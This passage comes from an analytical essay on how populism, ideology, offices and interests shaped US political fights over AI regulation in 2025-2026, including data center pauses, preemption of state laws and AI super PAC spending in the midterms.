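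For other conservatives, the objection is religious. Joe Allen, who has worked on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things a person could do. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traced evangelicals' objection to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Safety tests or payments to displaced workers would not answer this objection, because it applies even to a superhuman machine that is safe and profitable.

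Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, has made most of these arguments. She chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI companies. In The Washington Times (2026), she wrote that the billionaires who had censored conservatives now claimed to speak for Trump's movement. She also wrote about lost jobs, children who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and the risk that companies could lose control of AI. Her group organized the May 2026 letter in which Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for government approval of powerful models. According to Axios, the signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public.

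### Populists on the left

Sanders also talks about jobs and children, but his main subject is ownership. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that AI companies built their products from knowledge that belongs to everyone and from other people's creative work, so the public deserves a share of the profits and a say in what the companies do. He says "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" now make those decisions alone.

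Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has worked with Sanders on a bill to pause the construction of data centers, where companies train and run AI. Casar wants to stop companies from using personal data to set each person's prices or wages. He told Politico that he could "smell blood in the water", meaning that voters were angry about corporate price gouging and Democrats should use that anger.

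These demands go well beyond the early state bills on disclosure and bias. But Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are weak evidence for the populist explanation, because left-right ideology already predicts that very liberal politicians will want to restrain rich corporations. Republicans who want to restrain them and Democrats who don't would be better evidence.

### Their opponents in both parties

Republicans are on both sides. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a pro-development faction around David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Cruz sides with them in Congress and has proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations. President Trump mostly sides with them too. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he dismissed fears that AI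 threatened human existence as "a hoax".

Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that three groups on the right opposed this faction: populists who cared about blue-collar jobs, a pro-family group that cared about human dignity, and a national security group worried about China. Estes thought the three made up at least 80% of Trump's base, though he cited no poll. If he is right about the groups, many conservative critics of the industry are not populists.

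The pro-development Democrats are harder to identify. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that the party was choosing between a populist message against tech billionaires and one friendlier to innovation. Eleven advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, had deep ties to the industry. One Democratic staffer warned that simply condemning data centers could make the party look "myopic and one-sided".

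But even among politicians who like AI, the Democrats are more willing to regulate it than Cruz is. Lieu said his commission's aim was to get a federal standard for AI through Congress. Warner has drafted a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce legal duties on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf.

### How political scientists detect such alliances

A second dimension gives each legislator another position, *y*, besides the left-right position *x*. It could measure distrust of powerful companies. A bill then has two polarities, *a* for the left-right dimension and *c* for the new one:

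P(yes) = σ(*x**a* + *y**c* + *b*)

As before, *b* is the bill's popularity and σ turns the total into a probability. The table uses invented numbers for four legislators and three AI bills, and *b* = 0 for every bill. Liberals are at *x* = −1 and conservatives at *x* = 1, while populists are at *y* = 1 and industry supporters at *y* = −1. The last row assumes that each party has as many populists as industry supporters.

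| Chance of a yes vote | Purely populist bill (*a* = 0, *c* = 2) | Purely left-right bill (*a* = −2, *c* = 0) | Mixed bill (*a* = −1.5, *c* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist Democrat | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Populist Republican | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Pro-industry Democrat | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Pro-industry Republican | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Party difference | 0 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

In the mid-twentieth century, civil rights divided northern from southern Democrats, and researchers needed a second score, besides left-right position, to explain those votes. In recent Congresses a second score has added little. Populism would count as a new dimension only if a legislator's populism score predicted votes on related subjects such as trade or monopolies as well as on AI. Otherwise the score would only measure the legislator's opinion of AI companies.

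The far left and far right can also vote together without agreeing on anything. Suppose centrists write a compromise on AI. The left end votes no because it is too weak and the right end because it is too strict. Political scientists call this pattern ends against the middle. The usual one-line model can't produce it, because in that model the chance of a yes vote only rises or only falls from left to right. A simple model that can produce it is

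P(yes) = σ(*b* − *k**x*²)

With *b* = 2 and *k* = 1, a centrist at *x* = 0 votes yes with probability 0.88, while legislators at *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 each vote yes with probability 0.12. Fowler and Lewis study protest votes, in which very liberal Democrats reject their own party's bills. These votes can create this pattern when conservatives also vote no.

The two models imply different voting patterns on AI. If the ideological ends merely oppose the middle, they should block compromises together but rarely support the same strong bill. If populism is a second dimension, populists from both parties should also support the same restrictions, and the same Republicans should repeatedly vote against their party on AI. Cruz's position fits the second model better. His voting record is very conservative, so he is in the middle only if the middle means politicians who aren't populists.

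A compromise can draw criticism from both left and right without a revolt of the two ends against the middle, as a draft bill from June 2026 shows. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed to preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports criticism from both sides. But the Democratic critics included the commission led by Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee, whom progressive groups had called too close to the industry. Republican leader Steve Scalise also preferred another route, but he supported preemption.

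### Joint declarations

The best-known examples of left and right agreeing about AI are two public declarations, both connected with the Future of Life Institute. The first came out on October 22, 2025, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the signers, along with Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

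The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 64% figure is a better measure of that view, because people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing superintelligence.

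*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds demands for shutdown switches, tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for some executives. Its clauses against monopolies and bailouts address concerns of the left, while those on family and faith communities address concerns of religious conservatives. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals all endorsed the declaration.

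The declaration leaves out the subjects these people would disagree on. It says that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates, but not whether through taxes, wages or public ownership. It doesn't mention China or data centers. Many of the signers, including Rice, the billionaire Richard Branson and dozens of academics, aren't populists by any normal definition. The declarations show that worry about AI crosses party lines, but distrust of elites is only one possible reason for it.

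Signing a declaration is also much easier than sponsoring a bill. The bill to ban superintelligence that appeared in September 2026 came from Sanders and Casar, whom PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) calls "two leading progressive lawmakers". The bill would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI.

The history of Humans First suggests how hard it is to turn agreement into an organization. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money. The center is a research group whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047. Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right wing. Jason Hausenloy, who works on policy at the center, said the center and Humans First both wanted to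 stop "the elite" from making all the decisions.

Humans First held a launch meeting in March, where Allen appeared alongside Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes how the group became purely conservative under Kremer a month later. Kremer told Transformer that the two sides disagreed about Trump and that each needed its own supporters' trust. Allen left because of the split. Industry-friendly investors and activists had been calling the group a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement's donors have funded the Center for AI Safety. Kremer denied that the group was a front and said she had only recently learned what effective altruism was.

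The members of Humans First agreed about the AI companies but still divided by party. Ordinary voters are less divided. In a 2025 Pew poll, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That counts against a simple left-right explanation of public opinion, but it doesn't directly support the populist explanation. Direct support would require a poll showing that, within each party, people who distrust elites worry more about AI than people who don't.

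### Data centers

Data centers face opposition in both conservative and left-leaning communities. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a backlash against a 40,000-acre project in Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024. In June 2026 voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) cites a poll in which only 14% of respondents would support a data center for AI projects in their community.

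Kremer sees the issue as a populist one, comparing it in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) to the "disconnect between the elites and the base" that produced the Tea Party. Some of the protests she called for on July 18 were small. The Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers* reports 12 to 15 people in Charles Town, West Virginia, and doubts that the group was conservative. Transformer's reporter saw more than 30 at a protest in New Jersey, where most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First and had come to stop a local project.

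Local residents can object to data centers over electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks without distrusting elites. Few voters want a data center nearby, so politicians of every kind have a reason to listen. New York became the first state to pause construction when Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year halt. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Kristen Gonzalez, the progressive state senator who worked with her, had wanted three years. A White House official replied that "Democrats want to stifle innovation", even though conservative activists were also protesting against data centers.

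In Congress, the strongest evidence for a populist alliance came in November 2026. After heavy Republican losses in the midterms, Hawley urged his party to pass several measures before it lost its Senate majority, including a national pause on data centers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed one. A very liberal senator and a conservative one now supported the same drastic restriction, rather than just voting against the same compromise. But Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists only Democrats as supporters of the Ocasio-Cortez bill in the House.

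Newsweek also looked for senators who might join Hawley, using its own scorecard of lawmakers' statements and records on AI, where a lower score means more skepticism. Sanders scored 1.3 out of 5, Georgia Democrat Raphael Warnock 1.7, and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal just under 2. Hawley scored 2, Kansas Republican Roger Marshall 2.3, and Ohio Republican Jon Husted 3.2. Even among these potential allies, every Republican scored as less skeptical than every member of the Democratic caucus, though six senators are too small a sample to infer much about the other 94.

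Most of these possible allies wanted less than a national pause. Marshall supported local pauses, and Warnock wanted one in Georgia, with exemptions for projects that didn't raise bills or pollute. In February, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to make data centers use their own power sources so that households would not pay for them. Husted's bill would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment that data centers need. Trump said he would have signed it, and Husted blamed Democrats for blocking it. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, said that wanting companies to be accountable was "not the same" as wanting to halt construction.

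### Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that AI companies selling more than $200 million a year would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would go into a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block corporate decisions they thought harmed the public.

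Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay a 5% dividend each year, or more than $1,000 per person. The dividend would total $350 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of the country's roughly 340 million people would use almost all of it, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wanted it to fund.

The fund might also weaken the public's interest in restraining the companies. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare and public safety, but also financial solvency. They might still slow down an AI company, but if that lowered its value, everyone's payment could shrink and the commissioners would have to explain why.

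Three days after Sanders announced his plan, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The headline overstates their agreement. Sanders wanted to take half of each company by law and use the shares to control its decisions. Trump planned to meet the companies to discuss "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call, and did not propose public control. The Cato Institute estimated that his administration already had stakes in roughly 20 companies.

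Sam Altman of OpenAI had privately suggested a government stake to administration officials before Sanders publicly proposed one, so being open to the idea doesn't show that someone is a populist. Sacks's reaction is more useful evidence because it follows an old disagreement between right and left. He worried about the power of government, warning that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control, while Sanders worried about the power of companies.

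### Politicians who do not fit

Rand Paul opposed the moratorium, but his distrust of federal power explains this better than populism does. Defining populism as distrust of all concentrated power would include him, and that definition works for government surveillance, an issue on which Casar hopes to work with libertarians like him. But it fails on most other AI proposals, because a consistent libertarian would vote against both government ownership of the companies, which Sanders wants, and government inspection of their models, which Hawley wants.

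The 17 Republican governors who defended state laws in 2025 are another problem for the populism explanation. They wrote about protecting citizens, but in the same letter, quoted by Woolf, they praised "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance." They trusted the industry to make the country stronger and still wanted to keep their own laws.

People can favor AI safety rules without wanting to take power away from technology companies. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 despite owning an AI company. Spotlight PA reports that he has since become the world's first trillionaire, so he is an unlikely opponent of wealthy elites. In September 2026, he and Altman also endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced AI. Bannon suspected that the companies wanted the public to carry the risks while they would "keep all the upside", and he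 may be right about some of them.

Trump is perhaps the most awkward case for the populist explanation, because he is the most successful populist in modern American politics and has usually opposed strict AI rules. Its supporters could answer that he is not a populist about AI, but the explanation becomes circular if researchers call politicians populist because they attack AI companies. To test it, researchers would have to classify politicians first, for example by their votes on trade or banks, and then look at their positions on AI.

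Populism also predicts positions poorly if it replaces party instead of supplementing it. In the House committee vote on the moratorium in May 2025, every Democrat voted to remove it, whatever they thought of technology companies. Of the five Republican senators known or expected to oppose it before the compromise collapsed, Hawley is the clearest populist. Populism would have helped predict his position but not Paul's, and it would have been wrong about any Democrat friendly to the industry.

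Even Sanders and Bannon, who agree about the danger of AI and about the oligarchs, disagree about what to do. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon told the September conference that legislation would take too long and that he would prefer an order from Trump. They are further apart on China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether.

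## The case that interests and offices predict AI positions

Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium, while only about five of the 53 Republican senators opposed it openly. Neither ideology nor populism easily explains this difference, because the governors and senators belonged to the same party and answered to similar voters. But the moratorium would have taken power from governors and not from senators.

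People who explain politics by interests would expect this difference. They think politicians and companies mostly use arguments about federalism, children or China to justify what they already want. On this view, a governor who praises states' rights may come to favor uniform national rules after moving to the Senate.

The gap between the governors and the senators probably exaggerates the effect of office. Senators had to vote on a package that President Trump badly wanted, so criticizing part of it was riskier for them. Comparing Republicans from the same state is a better test because it at least holds the state's politics constant.

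### Texas: Angela Paxton against Ted Cruz

In November 2025, while Trump was considering an executive order against state AI laws, state senator Angela Paxton and 15 colleagues asked Texas's two US senators, Ted Cruz and John Cornyn, to defend the state's new AI law. The Texas Tribune reports that nine of the 16 signers were Republicans. When Trump signed the order in December, Cruz stood next to him. The order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Texas was due to receive up to $3.3 billion. According to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), the order also created a task force to challenge state laws in court.

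Paxton and Cruz don't seem far apart on AI itself. She said she wanted Texas to lead in AI and shared his goal of supporting innovation. They mainly disagreed about who should write the rules, and each favored their own level of government. In an earlier letter, quoted by The Dallas Express, Paxton wrote that with the moratorium, Congress would be "trampling on states rights".

But the nine Republicans were only about half of their party's members in the Texas Senate, and the rest stayed out of the dispute despite holding the same office. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, was married to Angela Paxton when the dispute began. He did not join a November letter against preemption from the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia, described in Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), even though a federal ban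 could have stopped him from enforcing Texas's AI law.

Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time, so he may have been thinking about the office he wanted rather than the one he held. That is plausible, but if we can explain a politician's position by either office, the explanation will fit almost anyone.

Politicians who change offices would make a cleaner test, since their ideology presumably stays much the same. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, voted against SB 1047 as a state legislator and then defended state AI laws as a member of Congress, the opposite of what her offices would predict. But she is only one person, and SB 1047 and the moratorium were very different proposals.

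### Utah: a state bill against the White House

The White House intervened directly against a Republican's bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative and former Google executive, wanted developers of the largest AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans. PYMNTS reports that the bill also protected whistleblowers and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

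On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah officials a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no other reason. Axios reports that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The bill never got a vote in the full House, which an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) attributes to the administration's intervention.

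Some state officials reacted as the office explanation predicts. Republican state legislators wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Utah's attorney general had already helped lead the November letter against preemption. The Utah House also had its own powers to defend, but it let the bill die after a one-sentence memo. Loyalty to Trump, or fear of him, explains that better than a state legislature's interest in protecting its powers does.

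Utah bills on deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships kept advancing after the memo, News From The States reports, but legislators backed down on the bill that put duties on frontier developers, the one the White House had singled out. The administration held similar conversations about bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, which Axios says originally resembled transparency measures in California and New York. Fiefia does not seem to have suffered for his bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he won his race in June.

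### Florida: Republicans with the same powers at stake

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights". AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights Special Session April 2026* describes it as requiring parental consent for children's chatbot accounts, making companies tell consumers more about their AI systems, and restricting government contracts with companies that did not comply. Republicans controlled both chambers of the state legislature. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2, but the House never voted on it.

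The House speaker, Daniel Perez, argued that the federal government under Trump should regulate AI, according to The Floridian's *'Political Shenanigans': DeSantis Slams House for not Filing AI, Vaccine Bills*. DeSantis put the bill on the agenda of a special session in April 2026, but the House refused to consider it again. DeSantis complained that voters had elected Republicans to protect them from a "Big Tech cartel", WGCU (2026) reports.

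Perez led one chamber of a state legislature but argued for leaving AI to Washington, so his office is a poor predictor of his position. State senators from his own party, with the same powers at stake, took the opposite side. Perez's quarrel with Governor DeSantis may explain more. WLRN (2026) describes the House under Perez as "staunchly opposed to most DeSantis ideas", and in the same special session the House also refused to take up the governor's proposal on vaccine exemptions. An objection to state AI laws alone would not explain that refusal.

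### Music in Tennessee and technology in California

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is an example of a local industry getting the law it wanted. Tennessee already let people control the commercial use of their name and image. The 2024 act extended that control to their voice and allowed lawsuits against companies whose tools mainly serve to imitate people without permission. The law also helps record companies, which can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them.

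Marsha Blackburn's defense of the ELVIS Act against the moratorium fits the interests of Nashville's music business, as does her short-lived compromise with Cruz, which was supposed to exempt the law. But Bill Hagerty, Tennessee's other Republican senator, represented the same industry and was not among the moratorium's known opponents. Blackburn had another reason to care about state power, because she entered the race for governor in August 2025.

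A state can have industries with different interests. Elon Musk's company xAI had built one of the world's largest AI data centers in Memphis by the time the Senate voted on the moratorium. Someone who knew only Tennessee's industries could have predicted that a senator from the state would take either side.

The local-industry explanation fits California's House Democrats less well. Nine of them publicly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and those who wrote to Governor Newsom cited damage to the state's economy. But California House Democrats (2025) sent Senate leaders their "strong objections" to the moratorium, which they should have welcomed if they were mainly protecting local AI companies, because it would have removed many of those companies' legal duties. In November Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, opposed new attempts to stop state laws through a defense bill or an executive order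 (Matsui, 2025).

These members could have opposed both measures consistently without trying to protect local industry. A Democrat who wanted federal rules could reject SB 1047 because it was a state bill and the moratorium because it contained no rules. The moratorium was also easy for them to oppose because it was a Republican proposal in Trump's budget package. Local industry may have influenced some of them on SB 1047, but it didn't outweigh these other considerations when they opposed the moratorium a year later.

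### The companies after SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and since then they have mostly asked for national rules instead of state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve AI companies of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked Washington to preempt state laws on frontier models. By December, Insurance Journal listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as supporters of national standards. Meta had also set up a political committee for California elections. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* calls this a chance to encourage friendlier regulation in the company's home state.

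Large AI developers' business interests explain their positions well. One light federal law would cost a large developer less than several strict state laws, and no law would cost even less. OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that Congress should regulate frontier models, but it has been most enthusiastic about federal rules when they would be light.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave SB 1047 qualified support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued publicly against the moratorium in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard. Anthropic sells similar products to OpenAI's and would face similar costs in complying with state laws.

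One can find a business reason for this. Anthropic sells heavily to companies, which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, and that reputation may also help it recruit researchers. But OpenAI has business customers and recruits researchers too. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and in 2023 the leaders' beliefs would have been a better guide to the two companies' positions than their revenue.

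### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

Interest and belief can also work together, as the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument to use in public, while the bootleggers could quietly help the politicians who voted for the ban. The two groups did not need to coordinate or like each other.

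Yandle's model helps explain what form a law takes as well as why it exists. A ban on legal Sunday liquor sales suits bootleggers better than an effective campaign against drinking, which would leave them with fewer customers. So when a company supports a safety rule, it is useful to check whether the rule's details favor that company over its competitors.

The model fits some of the smaller AI laws well. In Idaho, civil liberties advocates worried about biased pretrial software, and bail insurers worried about losing business to it. In Tennessee, sympathy for artists helped pass a law that record labels can also enforce.

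Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who feared disaster as the Baptists, and AI executives who wanted rules to keep out competitors as the bootleggers. The model applies just as well to the campaign against state laws, which Andreessen later helped to fund. Politicians can publicly cite worries about small startups and competition with China, and large AI companies and their investors would profit from lighter rules.

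In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that harming startups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also noted that a California law Anthropic had supported that year spared smaller companies its strictest duties, which applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

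Amodei's answer is convincing about startups. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic hoped to gain on OpenAI or Google, but rules that apply equally to all three would be a strange way to do that, especially as the other two also publish safety policies. To make a stronger charge, a critic would have to identify a duty that Anthropic could meet much more cheaply than OpenAI or Google could.

OpenAI, Google and Meta say that a national standard would spare companies, including small ones, a patchwork of state rules. "Capture" is a poor word for what the large companies wanted from preemption. They wanted to avoid regulation, as companies often do, and preemption would have let their smaller rivals avoid it too.

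### Who paid for the AI super PACs

The companies' disagreement reached the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The first large one, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

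The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave an affiliated nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that the money not go to elections. The same nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that supported Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even if none of that came from Anthropic, the condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees money for elections.

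Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. In March, Leading the Future backed three winners of Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina. One was Jessica Steinmann, a former Justice Department official whom Trump had endorsed, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois (Fortune, 2026), but he lost. Public First's candidates included Bores, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. The spending looks more like an industry dispute than a partisan one, since each side wanted allies in whichever party won.

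By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Two others had not yet faced voters. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 races. These records are less impressive than they look, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving modest sums to candidates who would win anyway.

The largest AI fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other counts of the total range from $21 million to $27 million, partly because they include different groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, on whom no AI company had spent heavily. Although Leading the Future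 had succeeded in defeating Bores, Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

### What happened in November 2026

Reports on the midterms often combine AI and cryptocurrency spending, which together came to about $250 million. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto. AI super PACs spent about $79 million, according to a count from her tracker that Stan cites. Crypto super PACs alone paid for the most expensive defeat, spending $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown beat Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who had written a bill on data centers' electricity costs.

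The AI networks mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The table covers only the AI money in the competitive races that White (2026) describes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of that money went to primaries, and White's count leaves out four races that were still too close to call on November 4. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance is a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

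| Race | Source of AI money | Amount | Position | Outcome for that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future network | $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1.0 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First network | $0.96 million | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.81 million | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
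| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $0.51 million | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.17 million | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.08 million | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $0.61 million | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won |
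| Colorado, 8th District | Public First network | $0.60 million | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First network | $0.26 million | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

About $7.6 million of the $9.1 million in the table, or 84%, went to the losing side, but the table covers only a small part of all AI spending. Adding the money for Bores and Jackson brings the known spending on losing sides to about $24 million, or 30% of the $79 million. The claim that most AI money backed losers is therefore right for these competitive races, but there is no good evidence for it across the whole election.

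The defeats also do not show that voters rejected the candidates' views on AI. Every losing candidate in the table whom an AI group supported was a Republican, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Neither Collins, who had helped defeat the moratorium, nor Marshall, who supported local pauses on data centers, was an obvious ally of the AI companies, yet both were among these losing candidates.

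Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that lawmakers who favored AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who won, so the 13 could reflect how common boosters were in the party. Newsweek also gives the share of boosters among defeated Senate Republicans as 60%, but two of five is 40%.

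The South Carolina Senate race is better evidence that AI hurt a candidate. Senator Darline Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and attacked her over costs that voters could see on their electricity bills. Donations meant to help Graham made that attack easier. In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

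### Which interest?

Donors whose candidate loses may still have judged their own interests correctly. Donors may also choose politicians who already agree with them, so a helpful vote after a donation is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. The more serious problem with predicting positions from interests is that politicians have several interests at once. State Republicans in 2026 had their own powers to defend, but they also faced a president who wanted them to give way and voters who disliked data centers.

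Ken Paxton's Senate campaign shows how hard it can be to predict which of a politician's interests will determine his position. As a state senator in 2013, Paxton voted for a tax exemption that helped bring data centers to Texas. The Texas Tribune reports that his political operation later received nearly $450,000 from donors connected to the industry. In the summer of 2026, after months of attacks from James Talarico, the Democrat who went on to defeat him, Paxton promised to repeal the exemption and said he would support banning AI data centers in rural Texas. Each of these choices served some interest of his, but someone who knew only about his donors would have predicted the last one incorrectly.

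## What happened when Congress had to agree on a federal law

The coalition that defeated the moratorium in July 2025 never had to agree on what an AI law should require. Over the next 17 months, politicians and companies proposed several national AI laws. The more serious proposals offered real federal rules in exchange for states giving up power, and the coalition's members had to decide whether to accept those terms.

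### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders began by trying again to stop state laws without writing federal rules. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. President Trump publicly asked Congress to do this or pass a separate bill. The Byrd rule does not apply to a defense bill, so Republicans would not have had to present the ban as a condition on broadband money. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic votes.

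The leaders never published an agreed text, so nobody knew exactly which state laws the proposal would displace, and they offered no new duties for developers in return. That made it easy for the old coalition to reunite. Josh Hawley, Florida governor Ron DeSantis, House Democrats and most of the country's attorneys general all objected. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption, and the final bill left it out.

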